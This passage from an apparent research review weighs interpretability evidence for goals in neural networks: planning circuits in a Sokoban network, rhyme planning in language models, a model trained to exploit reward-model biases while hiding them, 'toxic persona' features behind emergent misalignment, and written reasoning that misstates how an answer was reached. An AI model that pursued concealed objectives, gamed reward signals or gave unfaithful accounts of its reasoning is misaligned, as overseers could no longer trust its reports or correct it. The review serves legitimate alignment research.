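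2. Origin: the study shows whether the goal comes from the prompt or from training, and rules out a habit that leads to the same outcome in familiar situations.
3. Content: a variable inside the model stands for the outcome itself, and not just for a related topic or word.
4. Attitude: the variable works as a goal and not as a belief, so it stays the same when the model gets new information about its situation, even if its actions change.
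5. Organisation: the study traces how the variable affects the choice of actions, where the model compares it with the current state, and how the difference changes what the model does next.
6. Constitutive relevance: researchers have inhibited, stimulated and observed the proposed parts, with their activity in its normal range.
7. New situations: the explanation correctly predicts the model's behaviour in situations that played no part in finding it.

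## Features and circuits in studies of planning and hidden goals

Researchers have come closest to meeting these criteria in a small network that plays a puzzle game. Studies of language models examine more important behaviour, but in less detail.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network called DRC that learns the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of how boxes move. Yet it behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move. But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

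The network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them several times before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the numbers for a single square. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five steps, and in some levels the network replaced a route that would not have worked.

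To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same place, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the right first move to the start of the long route. The network then took the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer. Rerouting a box in the same way worked in 56–81% of levels, while random directions of similar size worked in 4–34%.

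These planned moves are features, and researchers could read and edit them without knowing how the network computes them. However, the features don't explain why the network normally takes the short route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the circuit in another trained copy of DRC. They didn't need probes, because single channels hold the plan. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole board. In one channel, a high value on a square means that the player will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes. The researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored but let the network recompute them from its current input, which kept their values close to normal. The share of levels solved fell by 58%. It fell by 41% when they did the same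 to 37 randomly chosen route channels, and by 11% when they did it to the 37 channels outside this group of 59.

Editing the channels for box movements made the network take a chosen alternative action 86% of the time, compared with 83% for an earlier probe. For the player's movements, the figures were 53% and 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

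The channels influence each other through small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. By reading these weights, the researchers worked out how it builds a plan:

1. Start: some weights respond to boxes, targets and the player, and activate the route channels on nearby squares.
2. Extend: others copy a planned move one square further. A planned push to the right spreads to the next square on the right if the route starts from a box, and to the next square on the left if it starts from a target. Weaker weights add turns.
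3. Prune: walls produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route. This weakens the route, so an alternative can grow.
4. Choose: channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the strongest direction wins.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the inhibition between two directions, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they made the values at certain walls positive in one level, the network planned a route through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same change stopped the pruning 85% of the time in channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in those for the next few moves.

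The circuit also explains the network's preference for short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of route length in the route channels, even though the network lost 0.1 points for every step in training. Routes grow by a few squares at a time, and a short one usually connects first and suppresses the others. If that is the whole reason for the preference, the network should choose a long route that has a head start. To test this, the researchers set the network's state to contain two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two.

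Bush and colleagues had also made the network take a long route, but by suppressing the short one. The head-start experiment is a better test of understanding because nobody would have predicted its result from a list of planned moves.

Knowing the circuit also helped repair a failure. The network, trained on 10×10 boards, could not solve some much larger levels because the activations faded as a route got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve a 40×40 level it had failed, but multiplying them by 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop.

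Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals by its own internal reasoning. The evidence for internal search is very strong, but the goal is harder to locate. Some channels mark the target squares, but on their own these are more like a belief about where the targets are. The targets count as goals because the weights build routes backwards from them. So the goal seems to lie at least partly in the weights, and a dictionary of the network's activations could list the targets and the planned pushes without showing that the purpose of the pushes is to get boxes onto the targets. A useful further experiment would be to edit the target channels and see whether the network pushes boxes to the wrong squares.

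Four other networks, trained from different random seeds, developed the same kinds of channels and weights. They agreed more closely than feature dictionaries usually do between runs, though the researchers were looking for a structure they already knew.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In a study published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to compose the rhyming line by improvising until the last word and then choosing one that fit.

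In the attribution graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The graph for "like" contained the same "rabbit" features. They promoted features for comparisons, which lead naturally to "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

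They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the new line ended with the injected word, and the model usually changed the rest of the line to suit it. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, steering had an effect only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

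The "green" feature responds to the word in ordinary text as well as during planning. It works as a plan here because it is active at the line break and later steps use it to choose the words leading up to "green". We can tell from the feature alone that the model is representing "green", but we need the circuit to know that this representation affects the words before it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce both that word (forward planning) and a context that suits it (backward planning). For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it is going to say "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an".

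In these models, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped smaller models choose "an" correctly. These effects became much weaker when all the other features were held fixed, which left the "accountant" features able to affect the score of "an" only directly. The connections between features were therefore an important part of the explanation.

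In rhyming couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen-3 models mostly began the second line without a plan. Later, features that detect the approaching end of the line made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of up to 60%. However, the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models had done little to prepare for it.

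Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models, the smallest with a billion parameters. They found that steering near the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They also removed the last word from second lines the models had written and asked the models to complete them without seeing the first line. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made that rhyme more likely.

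The studies' results differ partly because the interventions were at different positions. Maar and colleagues steered at either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever had the larger effect. Steering at the last word may just change the sound that the model looks up later. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the two positions separately. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. But when they replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme, up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched and kept relying on the last word, even though the information was present at the line break.

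In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer of information to five attention heads that attend from the line break to the rhyming word. Replacing any single head's output had no measurable effect, but replacing all five together changed the rhyme 46% of the time. A stricter version that isolated the path through these heads changed it 57% of the time. Only the interventions showed that the three models plan differently, because a probe would have suggested that they all plan in the same way.

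Choosing a rhyme is a modest goal, since it lasts for one line. These experiments change the goal and observe how the model adapts, but they don't test whether it can still reach the same goal when something interferes. A useful test would force an awkward word into the middle of the line and check whether the model still ends the line with "rabbit".

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a longer-lasting goal. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, and it can have biases that the language model learns to exploit. The researchers first trained their model on documents about a fictional study in which reward models gave higher scores to, for example, recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They then trained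 it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited biases they had left out of this second stage, and new ones described in the prompt. Training penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal them when asked.

Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded. Those three used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts. Feature dictionaries were clearly useful, but the teams combined several methods, so the result doesn't show that a dictionary alone would have been enough.

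Lindsey and colleagues later looked for the circuits, already knowing the objective. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on ordinary text and the fictional documents, but not on any conversations. One feature responded almost only to passages about the fictional study. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject. When they kept the same sentences but removed the conversational format, it was active in one of the 100, a request for a poem. The model therefore seems to represent the biases whenever it is acting as an assistant.

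Their attribution graphs show how this affects particular answers:

- In one example, the user asked for a one-line poem, and the model added a verse about its own poem. The bias features combined with features for poetry to promote an addition to the finished answer. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.
- Asked about law schools, the model listed some and then told the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime (42% of samples) or to vote (56%). Suppression reduced these to 6% and 0%.
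- Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model said "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from features for things like herbs, and only a little from the bias features. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

The researchers had trained the model directly to add chocolate to recipes, but not to write verses about its own poems or mention 9-1-1. The model seems to have acquired both the specific chocolate habit and a general tendency to please reward models. From its behavior alone, both would look like the same objective. Attribution graphs can distinguish them because the path that produces the chocolate habit doesn't pass through the bias features.

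It is less clear that the bias features represent a goal. They respond to documents that merely describe the biases, so they may represent a belief about what reward models score highly. In that case, suppressing them would change the answers by removing information about how to get a high score, while leaving the goal of getting one intact. The model's use of new biases described in a prompt fits this interpretation, since it treated them as information about how to reach an existing goal. None of the three graphs identifies a separate variable for the goal of getting a high score.

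### Personas and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more generally, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, after researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested bank robbery when asked about making money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features.

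The researchers compared the features' average activity before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each one and found the ten that changed the rate of misbehaviour most. The most effective of these responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, but this limit doesn't guarantee that activations stayed in their normal range.

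The feature was also useful for detecting misalignment, since the increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined. When they mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the feature's activity rose noticeably with only 5% incorrect data, while the test questions revealed misbehaviour only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but had become more deceptive.

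The researchers suggest that the model learns characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar features in four open models could raise misalignment to as much as 62%. The training documents that best explained these features included stories about villains and domination.

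No single feature accounts for everything the fine-tuned models do. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also questions whether the models are adopting a toxic character. In its experiments, models playing eight toxic characters answered a questionnaire about moral values. None of the characters answered like the models trained on insecure code, so the paper suggests that the usual assistant character has broken down instead of being replaced by a toxic one. Eight invented characters can't represent everything a model might have learned, but the result illustrates that changing a model's behavior by steering with a feature doesn't establish what the feature represents.

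Wang and colleagues at OpenAI thought that research on circuits might be needed to explain how these features interact. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, have begun this work on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. They fine-tuned three copies on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In each copy, they found a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. For each of 368 attention heads, they then copied the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activations along that direction.

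Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. To test each copy's top five, they replaced the heads' outputs with what the original model would have computed on the same text:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

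The answers remained as coherent as before. The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Replacing one copy's three shared heads with another's preserved an average of 59% to 119% of their effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

These results come from only nine prompts and don't yet amount to a full circuit. The experiments identify heads that matter, but not what those heads respond to or which later components use their outputs. The direction may also reflect the style or content of the example answers. Still, the method combines features and circuits usefully. Misalignment shows up over a whole answer, which leaves no single output token to trace back from, so the researchers started from a feature instead.

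Explaining emergent misalignment does not by itself explain a goal, because a toxic character may give harmful advice in many situations without trying to bring about any particular outcome. The studies measure how often models give bad answers, not whether the models keep pursuing an outcome when something gets in their way.

### Goals that models write down

Some evidence about goals comes from the reasoning that models write before answering. Hanna and Ameisen note that earlier researchers induced models to scheme, or work towards secret goals, and detected this by reading their reasoning.

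Written reasoning has an advantage over features and circuits because it can state a whole proposition and the model's attitude to it. A sentence like "I should act this way so that training doesn't change me" would be much more specific than an active feature for training. But a model's written reasoning may not match its computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the last digits and carrying the one, which is not the method in its attribution graph.

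A more worrying case involved a maths problem for which the user suggested an answer. The model's written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion, so the steps misrepresented its real reasons. Whenever the suggestion changed, the steps changed to reach the new answer. The graph didn't show why the model paid attention to the suggestion, because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

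Even honest reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that one model, late in training, wrote such elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being evaluated. A model may also correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Someone who saw it comply with a dangerous request might think it had a harmful goal, when it had misunderstood what the testers wanted.

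A model's written reasoning is sometimes consistent with the features researchers find. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reasoning models to give incorrect answers, and some then described themselves in their reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". This fits the features they found in GPT-4o, but the evidence would be stronger if the self-descriptions and the features had come from the same model.

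### How the cases compare

The table applies the seven criteria to the four cases where researchers looked inside a model. The judgements are approximate, and "untested" means the experiments described here don't settle the question.

| Criterion | Sokoban | Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Hidden objective | Toxic persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No outcome identified |
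| Origin | Training | Prompt | Training | Training |
| Content | Targets and planned moves | Planned word | What reward models like | A kind of character |
| Attitude | Partly in the weights | Untested | Possibly a belief | Untested |
| Organisation | Mostly traced | Partly traced | Partly traced | A few heads in a smaller model |
| Constitutive relevance | Strong evidence | Good evidence | Some evidence | Some evidence |
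| New situations | Yes | Partly | Untested | Partly |

Features were enough to detect or control behaviour in several of these cases. The toxic persona feature gave an early warning, and probes could redirect the Sokoban player, although nobody had traced a circuit for either. But the researchers needed to know what they were looking for. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI already had questions that revealed the misbehaviour. When they used only the training data, the relevant features still ranked among the top 100, but the researchers could not tell which of those features mattered without testing for misbehaviour.

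Circuits were most useful where the same feature could have played different roles. They helped to distinguish a planned word from one that was only present in the model's activations, and to distinguish a habit of recommending chocolate from a general objective. In Sokoban, the circuit was also the basis for predicting that the network would choose a longer route if that route had a head start, even though training had penalised extra steps. None of the language-model studies described here led to an equally surprising prediction about a goal.

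Sokoban was easier because each number in the network belongs to a square on the board, the network applies the same weights everywhere, and a plan is a route that anyone can see. A language model's goal might concern something with no fixed position or form, and it might affect many different answers without producing any single word that identifies it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing such behaviour back from a direction for a general kind of action, such as refusing a request. Haseeb and Tahir's experiment is similar, but they could calculate the direction from examples of the behaviour that they already had. Researchers would first have to find the behaviour or the feature if nobody suspected the goal. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss.
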